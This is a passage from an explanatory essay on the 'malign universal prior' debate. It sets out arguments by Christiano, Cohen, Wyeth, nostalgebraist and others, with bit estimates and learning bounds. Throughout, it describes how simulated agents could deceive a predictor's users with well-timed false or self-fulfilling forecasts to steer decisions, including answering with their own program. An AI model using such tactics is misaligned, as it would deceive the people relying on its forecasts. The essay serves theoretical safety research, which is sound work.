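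Simulators would want to act at pivotal moments, and Wyeth suggests that these have short descriptions. There are fewer than 2^40 programs shorter than 40 bits, so fewer than 2^40 moments can have a complexity below 40 bits. In a stream of 2^60 observations, fewer than one moment in a million is that simple. That fraction shrinks as the stream grows, and the user should eventually learn that no one intervenes at such moments.

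Suppose that simulators would intervene at exactly one of 1,000 critical moments, each equally likely, and that their combined hypothesis has 2^100 times the weight of the intended one. At the first moment, the predictor gives an intervention a probability of 0.1 percent. If no intervention ever happens, each passing moment rules out one possible date, and the probability of an intervention at the next moment rises. It reaches 1 percent at the 901st moment, 10 percent at the 991st, and almost 100 percent at the last, where the prediction is false.

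The predictor's total loss is about 10 bits over the first 999 moments and 90 bits at the last one. Simulators who spread their interventions evenly therefore have little effect on most forecasts. To produce a confident false forecast at a particular moment, they have to put most of their remaining weight on that moment. They might do this if one decision were clearly more important than all the others, but it is harder to arrange when many decisions matter about equally.

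Wyeth considers the counting argument clear-cut, but he does not think it answers the objection. He writes that complexity grows very slowly, so fear of simulators might affect the user's forecasts to some degree for many years, especially around important moments. His caution is reasonable, because a limit of a trillion simple moments should not reassure someone who will face a few dozen important decisions, all of which may come early.

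### Fast and slow convergence

The faster the universal predictor converges, the faster the fear of a well-timed false prediction declines. Leike describes the convergence as fast because the total number of errors is small for a simple source, but also as slow because no computable rate of decline bounds the error at every step from some point on. Rathmanner and Hutter also find fast convergence in one sense: on a computable sequence, the error at step t is below 1/t for all but a vanishing fraction of steps.

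The slow part comes from programs that contain an explicit instruction to switch. A program that switches at step n has about 2^−K(n) times the weight of the intended hypothesis, which sets a lower bound on the probability of a wrong bit at that step. Some very large numbers have very short descriptions, so for any computable rate of decline, there are always later steps at which the lower bound exceeds it.

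Leike's formula is stronger, because it applies to every step t and replaces K(n) with the complexity of the simplest number from t onwards. It cannot be right for individual forecasts. The next power of two always has a complexity of only about log₂ log₂ t plus smaller terms, so the errors would shrink no faster than roughly 1/log t. Errors of that size add up to infinity, but the total on a computable sequence is at most K ln 2.

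The formula does hold for a different quantity, the probability that the data will depart from the true sequence at some step from t onwards. This is a better measure of how long a predictor keeps giving weight to a late intervention. After a trillion observations, step 2^40 is still ahead, and a program can specify it with little more than the number 40. After a trillion trillion observations, the next power of two is 2^80, which takes about one more bit to specify. The lower bound on this probability therefore falls only by about half while the data grows a trillionfold.

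Slow convergence alone does not produce a confident error, because programs with an explicit switch contribute only a small probability of a wrong bit. But it adds to the danger from shorter malign hypotheses, because a user cannot calculate in advance any rate at which a good record, however long, will lower the probability that the predictor assigns to a late reversal.

### Forecasts that nobody scores

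All these limits count errors on data that eventually arrive. But many people would use a predictor to compare options, and they would see the outcome of only the option they chose. Gillen noted in passing that a goal-directed program could make false predictions about options the user is unlikely to take.

Suppose a farming cooperative asks the predictor every spring how wheat and barley would do. The predictor correctly predicts that wheat will do well, but wrongly predicts that barley will fail, when barley would earn twice as much. The cooperative plants wheat and the wheat does well, so the malign hypothesis behind the forecast has made no error on the data. The hypothesis can make the same false prediction about barley every year without losing weight. The limit of K/log₂(1/ε) confident errors does not apply, because the cooperative never observes the barley harvest.

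Matolcsi's story of the Oracle has the same structure. After humanity surrenders to the aliens, people can check the forecast about surrender, but never the one about war.

The version of the bound in *From SLT to AIT* holds for any inputs, including ones the user chooses based on earlier forecasts, but it sums the losses only over the input-label pairs that occur. If "barley this year" is never one of the inputs, the bound does not constrain the forecast for it.

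Random experiments would bring some of these forecasts back under the bound. If the cooperative planted barley in one randomly chosen spring out of every hundred, on average, a false forecast that gave the truth a probability of 2^−10 would add 10 bits of loss when tested, or 0.1 bits on average. For a source of 1,000 bits, the expected number of such forecasts would then be at most 10,000, which is finite but a hundred times the limit for forecasts that are always tested. Random experiments don't help with options that nobody dares to try even once, such as starting a war despite a forecast of disaster.

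This gap also appears in the theory of agents that learn by acting. In his thesis, Leike uses prediction results to show how an agent can learn the value of the policy it follows. The value of a different policy is harder to learn, because the agent may never see the consequences of following it. Leike also proves that an unlucky or adversarial choice of prior can make AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, misbehave drastically.

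### Forecasts that change the data

The other gap is that a forecast can affect what it predicts. A public forecast of a bank failure, for example, can change what depositors do. The convergence theorems assume that a fixed computable source generates the data. A world that reacts to the universal predictor's output may not be such a source, because no program can compute that output.

In the worst case, the world always does the opposite of what the predictor expects, which produces the unlearnable sequence described earlier. Leike credits this example to Shane Legg. People could create a milder version by using burglary forecasts to decide where to send the police, because acting on the forecasts could make them wrong.

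Self-fulfilling forecasts give malign agents a greater opportunity. Suppose a bank has a 99 percent chance of failing if the published forecast puts that chance above 50 percent, because depositors then rush to withdraw their money, and a 1 percent chance otherwise. A forecast of either 99 percent or 1 percent would be accurate once published. Both have the same expected log loss, about 0.08 bits, so no error bound favours the forecast that saves the bank.

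The regret bound still holds here, but it compares the predictor with its rivals on data that the predictor's own forecasts helped to cause. If the malign hypothesis holds most of the weight and the predictor announces a 99 percent chance of failure, the bank will probably fail. A rival hypothesis that gave failure a 1 percent chance then loses about 6.6 bits relative to the malign one, even though it would have been right if the predictor had published its forecast instead. The agents have caused the failure they wanted without making a false prediction, and their hypothesis now has a larger share of the weight.

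## Could simulated agents beat the direct description of the data?

The example with 900 and 1,000 bits assumed that the malign hypothesis was shorter than the intended one. Nobody has written out either program, so the two sides argue about which parts each would need and roughly how long those parts would be. Parts that both programs need don't affect the comparison. A difference of a few dozen bits in the remaining parts would decide which hypothesis dominates the forecast, since 30 bits changes the relative prior weight by a factor of about a billion.

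### Laws, starting conditions and a pointer

Wei Dai made a simple version of the comparison, which *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* quotes in full. He supposes that the user's universe and the simulators' universe are deterministic and have the same laws of physics, but begin differently. The simulators have colonised their universe and can run a trillion simulations of the user's world at once. Each is a full-scale physical copy with hidden nanobots that can interfere with crucial events. Each description then has three parts:

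real world = laws + the user's starting conditions + a pointer to the user's planet

simulated world = laws + the simulators' starting conditions + a pointer to one simulation

The laws cancel out, and Dai expects the remaining parts to be about equally long. The program need not describe the simulators, their technology or the nanobots, because all of these develop from the laws. He concludes that each simulation has roughly the same weight as the real planet, so a trillion of them far outweigh it. This requires civilisations like the user's to go on to run such simulations fairly often. He thinks the number of simulations more than makes up for the civilisations that don't run any.

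The number of simulations helps less than Dai suggests, because picking out one copy from a trillion takes 40 bits, which cancels the gain. The length of the simulated version depends on how many bits it takes to point to the site that holds the copies, and on what fraction of the simulations there reproduce the user's world. Suppose pointing to the real planet takes 300 bits, and one simulation in a million reproduces the user's world, which adds 20 bits to the simulated version. If pointing to the site takes 200 bits, the simulated version takes 220 bits, 80 fewer than the real one. If pointing to the site also takes 300 bits, the simulated version takes 320 bits, 20 more than the real one.

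A commenter on Wyeth's post described a case where even the starting conditions cancel. Simulators might arise later in the user's own universe and reuse the records of what the user fed into the predictor. A program could read those records instead of the original sensor, so only the two pointers would differ. These simulators would have the exact data without simulating anything. But they would also know how the user's decision turned out, and might exist because of it, so it is hard to guess what they would want to change.

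Dai's simulators don't need to know how a program reads bits out of their universe. If the program finds the user's sensor by what it looks like, it will also find the simulators' copies of that sensor. In Christiano's original version, the agents write the data into an output channel themselves, so they need some idea of where the channel is.

### An output tape that nobody inside can see

About five years after Christiano's post, the AI safety researcher Michael Cohen argued that the agents could not know enough about the channel. He pictured each hypothesis as a Turing machine with several tapes. The agents live on the work tapes, where the machine does its calculations. The machine writes its forecasts to a separate output tape, which it can never read. The contents of that tape therefore have no effect on the agents' world, so no experiment of theirs can reveal them.

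In Cohen's version of the prior, the rules for the output tape are also independent of the rules for the work tapes. For every machine that writes a 1 in some situation, an equally likely machine runs the same universe but writes a 0.

He gives the example of a machine with ten internal states, two work tapes and an input tape. It reads a 0 or a 1 from each tape, so it can be in 80 situations. In each one it can write a 0, write a 1 or write nothing, which makes 3^80 possible output rules. Choosing one of them takes about 127 bits. Agents who had worked out all their physics would still have no reason to prefer any of these rules. They might discover that the seventh state organises the large-scale structure of their world and build a beacon around it, but that state may not affect the output.

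Cohen thinks the agents' only clue is that they exist. If they assume that somebody is still running their machine because its output matches some data, then the output must have been right so far, and their best policy is to carry on as normal. They should also expect the output to depend on the complicated parts of their universe, because a much simpler machine could have produced the same bits if they came from a simple region. To control the output, the agents would therefore have to reshape the things their civilisation cares about most, and the few who wanted to try would not get permission. Most would also oppose a deliberately false forecast, because they would expect it to end their world.

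Christiano replied that his users reason about the universal prior in the abstract and don't actually run all these machines, so nobody would switch the agents off after a bad forecast. His agents also aim only at channels that have not yet output anything, because a program that started its output long before the agents evolved would almost certainly have failed to match the user's camera. The intended hypothesis likewise outputs nothing until somebody builds the camera.

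### Channels likelier than a camera

Christiano's main answer is that the agents only have to control some channels that have more weight than the one that reads the user's camera, even if they don't know which channel is the real one.

None of the 3^80 rules in Cohen's example reads a camera. The user's data might be a pattern of magnetisation on a hard drive that is moving through space, and reading it would take many more internal states. Christiano therefore considers every way of extending a given physics so that it produces output. Most extensions output garbage. He supposes, purely for illustration, that a fraction 2^−1000 of them read one particular camera, while 2^−600 read data from the highest-energy events in the universe. A civilisation that could cause those events could write the data into them. Its channel would have 2^400 times the weight of the camera's, even though any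 given extension would be very unlikely to use it.

The same civilisation could also arrange star-sized clumps of matter, send signals out to infinity, or build a quadrillion cameras. In a universe that runs on the Game of Life, it could encode the data in the successive states of one cell, which is far easier to specify than a hard drive made of thousands of moving patterns. The civilisation would never find out whether any of these methods had worked.

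Cohen asked how the agents could favour a 1 over a 0 if the two were perfectly symmetrical. Christiano's answer uses the data the user has already seen. Suppose the agents want a user who has seen the string x to expect a 1 next. They send x followed by a 1, using photons of one frequency for 1s and another for 0s. A program that reads the frequencies the wrong way round gets every bit of x wrong, so the user's data rule it out. Any program that reads this message and matches the user's data predicts a 1.

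This seems to answer the symmetry argument. The agents lose about one bit of weight by not knowing the code, but their message stays intact. The intended hypothesis loses a similar bit because it has to specify which camera signal counts as a 1. Cohen later withdrew the claim that the agents were totally ignorant. A machine's output is probably simple relative to the world it computes, so if the agents wrote a particular 1,000-bit string somewhere, they would make the output slightly more likely to contain it. He still thought this gave them very limited and imprecise control.

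Christiano made up the figures of 2^−600 and 2^−1000, so they are not evidence. He also mentions that the agents are at a disadvantage because they live later in history than the camera's builders, and in a world where more is going on, so a rule like "find something interesting and read from it" has more to choose from. He considers both effects small. He argues more persuasively that the agents can pick whatever is easiest to read, while the camera's builders were not trying to make it easy for a Turing machine to find. He challenged Cohen to describe any rule for reading the camera that was simpler than every rule the agents could exploit. Cohen answered that the camera was the wrong thing to compare the agents with.

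### A program that looks for important data

The agents copy data from many users, so even if they control a channel, they will copy this particular user's data only some of the time. Cohen pointed out that this must also be counted against the malign hypothesis. Christiano replied that the penalty is only the logarithm of the number of predictions the agents want to influence. For a trillion such predictions, the penalty is 40 bits, which would reduce the malign hypothesis's lead in his illustration from 400 bits to 360.

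But a program could target important data without relying on agents to do so. It would search through possible universes for people who use the universal prior to make important decisions, choose among them in proportion to their weight in the prior, and output the data that the chosen person was trying to predict. This direct program gets the same anthropic update as the agents. It never describes a particular camera, as the intended hypothesis does, and it contains nobody trying to deceive the user, so it isn't a malign hypothesis either.

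Picking out this user from everyone else who makes important decisions takes the same number of bits for the direct program as for the agents, so it doesn't affect which description is shorter. That leaves Cohen's question of whether it takes fewer bits to say what makes data important or to describe a universe whose inhabitants sometimes copy such data. If the direct program is much shorter, the agents don't corrupt the forecasts, even when the intended hypothesis has almost no weight.

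Cohen estimated the parts in bits. He gave ranges that he thought had a 50% chance of containing the figure he would reach after an hour's work on the question.

| Part of the description | Cohen's estimate | Range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agents arise | 18 | 10 to 50 |
| Output has not yet begun | 18 | 10 to 30 |
| Agents guess a channel they can control | 40 | 18 to 150 |
| Agents choose to imitate important data | 15 | 8 to 35 |
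| Agents deviate at a critical moment | 5 | 1 to 12 |
| Malign hypothesis in total | 96 | |
| Direct program | 30 | 18 to 100 |

On these estimates the direct program is 66 bits shorter than the malign hypothesis, which gives it about 7 × 10^19 times as much weight. The ranges allow very different answers, since their low ends add up to a malign hypothesis of 47 bits and their high ends to one of 277. Cohen notes that the ranges are fairly correlated, so if the malign hypothesis is longer than he thinks, the direct program may be longer too.

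The agents cannot improve their total much by aiming at fewer people. If they copied data from only one important user in 128, each of those users would receive 7 bits more weight, but any particular user would have a 99 percent chance of being left out. If different civilisations chose different targets and together covered every important user, only about 1 percent of them would be aiming at any one user, which would cancel the 7-bit gain.

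A post by interstice, listed in *Malign Prior Arguments*, uses "lexical update" to mean the part of the agents' advantage that comes from targeting users whose universal machine favours the agents' universe. Interstice at first disputed that this update existed, but accepted it after a comment from Christiano. Cohen grants the agents the update, but thinks the direct program could use the same version of the prior, in which case the update favours neither side.

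### Searching for messages

Christiano objected to the first three items in the table, arguing that a malign hypothesis can also search. Its program would scan many universes for a pattern that agents could have engineered to attract attention, then output whatever the pattern encodes. It would not have to start with one universe and depend on its inhabitants finding the right channel.

The direct program has to look for important predictions, while the malign program can look for whatever is easiest to specify, such as the most frequent sequence or the highest-energy experiments. Agents who foresee the search can put their message there. Christiano thinks it extremely likely that some such pattern is simpler to specify than an important prediction. He would also remove most of the 15 bits for choosing to imitate important data, because the program can search for a pattern that rarely appears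 unless somebody is trying to send such a message.

Cohen agreed that a search would save a significant number of bits compared with his first three items. He lowered his estimate for the channel from 40 bits to 25, with a range of 15 to 60. But he added that the search would make the program longer in other ways. If the program found several messages, it would need a rule for combining them or choosing between them, and another for turning their physical form into bits. His first impression was that the two searches were within 8 to 15 bits of each other in length.

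The table below shows how these concessions change the totals. The last two rows assume that the search for messages could be up to 15 bits shorter or longer than the 30-bit direct program, and they keep Cohen's 5 bits for the decision to deviate.

| Way of counting | Malign hypothesis | Direct program | Direct program's lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cohen's first estimates | 96 | 30 | 66 |
| Cohen's revised estimate for the channel | 81 | 30 | 51 |
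| Search for messages, with 15 bits for choosing to imitate | 35 to 65 | 30 | 5 to 35 |
| Search for messages, without those 15 bits | 20 to 50 | 30 | −10 to 20 |

If Christiano is right about both changes, either the direct program or the malign hypothesis could be ahead. If the direct program leads by 20 bits, the malign hypothesis gets about a millionth of the direct program's weight. If the malign hypothesis leads by 10 bits, it gets more than 99.9 percent of their combined weight. Christiano expects the agents to control either every important prediction or a tiny fraction that nobody needs to worry about.

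### How often would agents try?

Cohen's last two items for the agents add up to 20 bits, so about one civilisation in a million imitates important data and then deviates. Christiano found this surprisingly low, though not indefensible. The 5 bits for deviating reflect Cohen's guess that 31 out of 32 civilisations that tried to control their output would do so to keep their own world running.

Christiano also argued that agents could limit what they give up by acting only with some small probability. Cohen thought this would gain them nothing. Someone who won't pay $100 for a pair of shoes could instead buy them with a probability of 1 percent. They would pay $1 on average, but they would get the shoes only one time in a hundred.

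Christiano replied that influence over a forecast does not fall in proportion to weight. If the agents have 1,000 times the weight of the intended hypothesis, they hold 99.9 percent of the total. If they halve their probability of acting, they still have 500 times its weight and hold 99.8 percent, so they halve their expected losses from acting while keeping almost all of their influence. Agents who were 20 bits ahead could act with a probability of one in 1,000 and still be about 10 bits ahead.

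So if the agents would otherwise have a large lead, a weak motive is a poor reason for confidence. The argument does not apply to agents who start out behind, because they have no weight to spare.

### Describing the prior in its own language

Christiano also thought 30 bits was too few for the direct program, because that program has to define the universal prior. To do so, it must describe the universal machine in the machine's own language, and he expected even a simple description to be much longer than the simplest universes the language can express. The agents' program doesn't need to include this definition, because the agents work it out themselves.

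Cohen replied that the agents face the same kind of overhead. He argued that advanced agents live only in universes that can carry out general computation, so he expects universes where simple computations arise to be at least as common as universes where life arises. He counts the direct program as a simple computation. He acknowledged that Christiano had thought about this a lot and that intuitions could reasonably differ.

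Christiano's two arguments can each apply in full, but probably not to the same malign program. A program that simulates a single universe until agents evolve does not need a definition of the prior, but it needs bits to specify Cohen's first three items. A program that scans many universes for messages avoids those items, but it has to specify which universes to scan and how to run them, as the direct program does.

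The direct program is a serious problem for the objection because it could beat the agents even if they exist, want influence and have the advantage over a program that points at one camera. Whether it does depends on the length of a formal definition of "an important decision made with the universal prior", which nobody has written. Thirty bits is less than four characters of ordinary text, so the estimate is plausible only if some very short program happens to work. The same is true of the estimates for the agents.

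### Users that no program can simulate

nostalgebraist's doubt about the agents' search for users, from August 2024, is more basic. The agents live inside a program, and no program can compute the universal prior, so they cannot simulate anyone who uses it.

If the users live in universes where physics can do what no program can, the agents could not simulate those universes. If the users instead live in computable universes and use a practical substitute for the universal prior, the agents could simulate those universes, but controlling the universal prior would not necessarily let them control the substitute.

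A practical substitute for the universal prior would probably favour fast programs, because simulating a whole universe to predict one camera would take too long. The agents' program is short but extremely slow, so it would have a high weight in the universal prior but a low weight in the substitute. nostalgebraist concludes that the agents cannot reason about the universal prior well enough to use their influence over it, and that they have no influence over the substitute, which they can reason about.

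If the agents simulated the users of a substitute, they would be simulating a universe that contains a predictor simulating them, because a substitute is vulnerable only if it sometimes runs the agents' program. Each layer also contains many irrelevant galaxies and other programs, so it runs more slowly than the layer around it. By the time the innermost copy of the agents reached the moment when the predictor read their message, that moment would be far in the real agents' past. nostalgebraist allows that the agents could jump ahead by reasoning instead of simulating. That might be enough to find the channel, since a channel that a predictor has used once will probably be used again. Deciding which message would serve their goals is harder, because they would have to forecast events in another world over an enormous stretch of time.

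### Is a rough understanding enough?

Several people replied that the agents can manipulate someone who relies on the prior without reproducing it. One commenter imagined being one of ten experts advising a government. An expert can gain influence by guessing what makes officials trust someone and where the other nine are weak, without building a copy of the government and the other experts.

Another commenter pointed out that the other nine can reason the same way, so an expert who wants to steer the outcome has to know that the others are worse at it. The first commenter answered that this is an ordinary game in which everyone moves at once, which people can play well even though each player has to think about the others' thinking.

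In another example, a group of people have to find the volume of a pyramid. Each person has different measurements and knows which kinds of measurements the others have. A good geometer can tell, without modelling anyone's mind, who has enough information to find the exact answer and who can only set limits on it. Agents might similarly use general facts about universes to work out what other civilisations would do. But the example assumes that everyone is perfectly good at geometry. If some people make mistakes, the geometer has to know something about how they think.

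nostalgebraist's response was that an approximation can be close and still lead to the wrong conclusion. In fluid dynamics, a thin layer of air next to an aeroplane's wing behaves quite differently from the rest of the air. The layer takes up almost no space, but someone who left it out would badly mispredict the forces on the wing. nostalgebraist suspected that self-reference has a similar effect. If the agents use an approximation of the prior, the people they model inside it must use a cruder one, and the people inside that must use a cruder one still. Nobody has shown whether this series settles down or what it would settle on.

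The defender of rough understanding replied that practical methods often handle this kind of regress by approximating the deeper levels crudely. A chess program has to account for an opponent who is accounting for it, and some programs play quite well by treating both sides' moves as random after the first few. There is also theoretical work on reflective oracles, imaginary devices that answer questions about programs that can consult the same device. They avoid contradictions by answering at random when any definite answer would make itself false.

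Another participant doubted that reflective oracles would help the agents. If a world always does the opposite of the oracle's forecast, the only consistent forecast is random noise. If the world does whatever the oracle predicts, many forecasts are consistent, and the agents can't control which one the oracle gives. The defender answered that consistency can still provide a lot of information. If the agents have 2^100 possible actions and only two are consistent, consistency provides 99 of the 100 bits needed to identify the action. The doubter accepted that games can narrow a prediction this way, but wanted a formal model of the agents' situation, which neither of them had.

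Before the agents can influence a decision with a false forecast, they have to match the user's data up to the critical moment. Until somebody acts on the universal predictor's output, nothing uncomputable has to affect those data, so a program may be able to reproduce them exactly. Once people have acted on the predictor's forecasts, later data can depend on something that no program can compute, and the agents may no longer be able to copy them. So nostalgebraist's objection leaves the agents able to attack a first important decision, and it makes later data harder to predict for every hypothesis, including the intended one and the direct program.

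The agents also need to know which forecast would serve their goals, but a rough understanding could be enough. For example, if somebody is about to ask the predictor what program to run, the agents do not have to calculate the universal prior to see that answering with their own program would help them.

### Approximating the prior from below

One commenter replied that there is a fairly clear sense in which someone can use the universal prior, because a program can approximate it from below. The program runs more and more other programs for longer and longer, and adds to a string's probability each time it finds another one that prints the string. The estimate never falls, and it converges to the true value in the limit.

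nostalgebraist answered that nobody can calculate how close such an estimate is at any given time. This matters a great deal for forecasts, because a forecast is a ratio of two probabilities. Suppose that, after a long run, the estimate for the data followed by a 1 is 0.0003 and the estimate for the data followed by a 0 is 0.0001. The forecast for a 1 is then 75 percent. If a slow program with a weight of 0.01 later turns out to print the data followed by a 0, the forecast falls to about 3 percent. Both estimates were valid lower limits the whole time, but the forecast moved from a strong expectation of a 1 to a strong expectation of a 0.

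The agents' own universe is one of these slow programs. A user who stops the calculation early will not have run that program long enough to include the agents' message, so approximation from below restores the agents' influence only over users with enormous computing power.

The commenter also noted that a program can draw random samples from the universal prior by feeding coin flips to a universal machine. These samples do not easily yield a forecast, since hardly any of them will match the data so far. The commenter mostly agreed with nostalgebraist about these limits, but thought such approximations might still be good enough in practice. The commenter conceded that there was no clear mechanism for precise manipulation.

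Christiano had already answered part of the objection in his exchange with Cohen. His users reason about the prior without running its programs, much as a mathematician can prove facts about a number without computing all its digits. If they reason well, they may conclude that simulated agents hold much of the weight. But the agents gain from this only if the users' conclusions depend on what the agents would actually do. Christiano said that the agents' hypothesis would lose weight if only a few of them reasoned this way, and that the whole argument would fail if none did.

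nostalgebraist found a further difficulty in this picture. If users and agents are all living in computable universes and reasoning about where they are, they are in the same position. Agents who decide to manipulate people like themselves should expect others to decide the same, and would then be paying to make the prior less reliable for themselves. They would do better if nobody manipulated it. The main reply, which resembles Xu's, was that some powerful civilisations may be naive enough to act on the prior anyway. nostalgebraist and the author of this reply ended up largely in agreement, including on the possibility that nobody actually manipulates the prior.

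Another participant thought nostalgebraist was basically right, but would call the scenario confused rather than the argument wrong. That is fair. Because the prior is uncomputable, nobody can tell how the agents would use their weight in it until somebody says how the user gets access to the prior and what the agents can know about it. But this does not show that malign hypotheses have little weight.

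### What the agents' universe must be like

Wyeth's obstacles for the simulators are harder to overcome together than one at a time. The simulators' universe must be simple and also produce intelligent life without special instructions. In *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, he explains that if the program had to contain a definition of intelligence, it could use that definition to find the user directly, without the simulators. That shorter program would be similar to Cohen's direct program.

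The same problem makes it hard to avoid needing early evolution. The program could start reading when it recognised a civilisation, instead of at a specified late moment, but then it would need a definition of intelligence after all. Wyeth suspects that every simple solution to the timing problem fails for this reason. Christiano's agents might remove the need for that definition by creating a physical signal that is easy to recognise and never occurs naturally, though the program would still have to describe the signal.

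If the user's universe is complicated, the simulators need more computing power, because they have to simulate many more universes before they reach it. If they also have to coordinate with rivals, they again face nostalgebraist's difficulty, which is that civilisations in computable universes cannot calculate the universal prior and so cannot easily work out how much weight their rivals have. Despite these obstacles, Wyeth finds no obvious logical flaw in the argument.

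### X4vier's objections

*Weak arguments against the universal prior being malign* (2018), which *Malign Prior Arguments* attributes to X4vier, raised several of these points before Cohen did. X4vier argued that the agents' output channel would be unnatural, because most simple channels start at the beginning of time, not after a civilisation has evolved. If the predictor also receives inputs, the agents would need an unnatural input channel as well. Christiano replied that a camera is an unnatural channel too, and he found it hard to see how a camera could beat the channels simulators control.

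X4vier pointed out that an equal penalty would not be enough. The channel accounts for almost all of the intended hypothesis's complexity, so the agents can win only if their channel is much simpler to specify. Christiano expected it to be, because the agents can choose the least awkward channel and also get the anthropic update. He added that the real competitor was probably also a program that searches for important data that somebody is trying to predict with the universal prior. This is Cohen's direct program, which Christiano already thought would have to be very short to compete.

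X4vier also argued that the agents might not find all the necessary computing worthwhile, because it would gain them only a small share of influence over somebody else's beliefs. They might prefer to simulate happy copies of themselves.

Christiano answered that the agents could do the calculations once and send the results through many channels. It also wouldn't matter much if 90 percent of civilisations found the task too hard, as long as there were not many such hurdles. Each independent hurdle that stops 90 percent of civilisations adds a penalty of about 3.3 bits for the agents, so ten would add 33 bits, more than Cohen's whole estimate for the direct program.

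X4vier ended up agreeing with Christiano, but Christiano had conceded a point about exact historical simulation. Simulating the user's history in every detail may make some data much easier to predict, but it could take a great deal of computation. Agents who skipped it would predict worse and lose weight to the intended hypothesis. Christiano said this would not protect users who only reason about the prior, because they could not check the history any better than the agents could. But it could mean that the actual universal prior, conditioned on real data, is benign. He thought this probably would not matter in the end, because some universes may be so large that their inhabitants could easily simulate ours exactly.

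## What survives when the predictor has to be computable?

Any predictor that people can run is computable, so the guarantee and the objection matter in practice only if they also hold for computable predictors. One might hold without the other, because the guarantee relies on including every program and the objection on giving weight to a few extremely slow ones.

### No computable predictor learns every pattern

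In 1963 the American philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument against Carnap's project of a formal inductive logic. A short version takes any computable predictor and builds an infinite sequence against it, one bit at a time. Each bit is the one to which the predictor gives a lower probability after seeing the earlier bits, or a 0 if the probabilities are equal. The predictor therefore loses at least one bit at every step, as the universal predictor did under the same construction earlier. But this time a program can print the sequence, because it only has to run the predictor and apply this rule.

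That program is barely longer than the predictor. A predictor that takes a million bits to write down therefore fails forever on a source whose program is little more than a million bits long. The universal predictor would make at most about a million wrong guesses on the same source. It is exempt from Putnam's argument only because no program can compute its forecasts.

A program can approximate the universal prior from below, but Sterkenburg shows that no program can do the same for the predictor's forecasts, which are ratios of prior probabilities. If a program could approximate from below the probability that the predictor gives to a 1, another program could use it to write 1s until the approximation rises above 1/2, write a single 0, and repeat. The approximation would always rise above 1/2 eventually, because the predictor's probability for a 1 approaches 1 on an endless run of 1s.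 The resulting sequence would be computable, but the predictor would give a 1 a probability above 1/2 every time a 0 arrived. It would therefore make infinitely many wrong guesses on a computable sequence, which the error bound rules out.

A program can still produce estimates of each forecast that eventually settle on the right value, but a user has to stop at some point and act on the current estimate. If a computable rule decides when to stop, the rule and the estimates together make a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it. If no computable rule decides, the user needs an ability that no program has. Sterkenburg adds that the argument works against predictors that can consult a hypothetical device that identifies which programs halt. He concludes that "there can be no universal prediction method".

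He also doubts that practical methods should treat the universal predictor as an ideal to approximate, because for any computable predictor, someone could choose a universal machine and limits under which it counts as an approximation. This is a fair complaint about the word "approximation", but it is weaker against a proposal that fixes the machine and the limits first and then proves something about the result.

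Sterkenburg cites a related dilemma from the philosopher Sven Neth, who argues that two defenses of Solomonoff induction don't work together. When critics complain that the choice of universal machine is arbitrary, defenders reply that predictors based on different machines almost surely converge as data from a computable source accumulate. They answer the complaint that nobody can run the predictor by saying that people can use computable approximations. But each approximation fails on some computable sequences that another approximation may learn. On such a sequence, one predictor could approach certainty while the other never does better than a coin flip. A user of an approximation therefore can't count on more data to correct a bad choice of machine.

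### Keeping only short, fast programs

A predictor that has to leave some programs out can still come with a guarantee about the ones it keeps. In *From SLT to AIT* (September 2025), Bushnaq limits each program's length, number of steps and memory use. His predictor runs every program of exactly T bits and stops any that reaches a limit. All the programs start with the same weight, 2^−T.

Short programs still end up with more weight. If a program needs only C bits, the other T − C bits can be anything, so 2^(T − C) of the T-bit strings behave identically. Their combined weight is 2^−C. The usual argument from dominance then gives

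total loss of the cut-off predictor ≤ total loss of any program within the limits + the length of that program

The true source may be too slow to fall within the limits. Suppose the best program within them is 5,000 bits long and loses 0.01 bits more per forecast than the true source. After a million forecasts, the cut-off predictor has lost at most 15,000 bits more than the true source. The 5,000 bits for the program's length stay fixed, but the other 10,000 grow with the number of forecasts, so the predictor's probabilities need not converge to the true ones.

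How good this guarantee is depends on whether any program within the limits predicts well. Bushnaq accepts that some problems probably have no efficient predictor. He points out that people predict many things fairly well with the computing power they have, and says he doesn't know why.

The choice of machine matters somewhat more than before. A program moved to another machine needs an interpreter, and it also runs more slowly. If it took t steps on the first machine, it may take a multiple of t log t on the second, so the second machine needs a higher time limit to give the same guarantee.

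Putnam's argument applies to the cut-off predictor too, but the sequence that defeats it can't be printed within the limits. Printing it requires running the whole predictor, which runs 2^T programs for every forecast. Even if T is only 100 bits, that is about 10^30 programs, so the cut-off predictor is computable but nobody could use it.

### The same bound for a neural network

A neural network's forecasts depend on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Bushnaq considers a learner that starts with a uniform prior over all parameter settings within some range. The learner updates this prior by Bayes' rule after each example and averages the forecasts of all the settings, weighted by their updated probabilities.

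Choose any single setting as a reference and any tolerance ε. Some fraction of the range consists of settings that agree with the reference to within ε bits, in the logarithm of every probability, on every possible input. Write that fraction as 2^−V. Over N examples,

total loss of the learner ≤ total loss of the reference + V + Nε

V takes the place of program length. If the settings within 0.001 bits of a good network fill a fraction 2^−10,000 of the range, then after a million examples the learner is at most 11,000 bits behind that network. A larger tolerance makes V smaller and Nε larger, so the best choice of ε depends on the amount of data.

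Like Bushnaq's bound for programs, this one still holds if the kind of input changes, for example from photos of animals outdoors to photos of animals indoors. Singular learning theory, an established theory of Bayesian learning in neural networks, assumes that the examples are independent draws from one distribution, so it is of little help with such a change. Bushnaq's bound is more general because the definition of V requires agreement on all possible inputs, not just on average. This stricter requirement can make V larger, but a user who can rule out some inputs, such as very bright images, may get a smaller V.

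The main gap between the theorem and practice is that the theorem's learner averages over every parameter setting, while ordinary training follows a path through the settings and stops at one. The theorem also requires a reference setting that predicts well, and it gives no estimate of V for any real network.

It also doesn't show that a network's prior resembles a prior over programs. Bushnaq guesses that a program-based learner could match any network-based learner, apart from the extra bits needed to describe the network's architecture, because programs can simulate networks. He thinks the reverse is probably false in general. For instance, a family of polynomials would satisfy his definition of a network, and a uniform prior over polynomials probably looks nothing like a prior over programs.

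He had hoped to prove the reverse for transformers, the architecture behind current language models, when they write out intermediate steps. Such a transformer can simulate a machine with limited time and memory. But a short program leaves many parameters unused, and his proof needs those parameters to be able to take any value without affecting the calculation. In the discussion under *From SLT to AIT*, he explains that his constructions give them some freedom but not enough, which multiplies the program's length in the bound by a factor greater than one. If that factor were 2, a 1,000-bit program would get the bound that a 2,000-bit program should have.

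### A small average error

Both of Bushnaq's results assume that the learner computes its mixture exactly. A trained network only approximates its target mixture, and *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) works out how much the approximation error can worsen the network's predictions.

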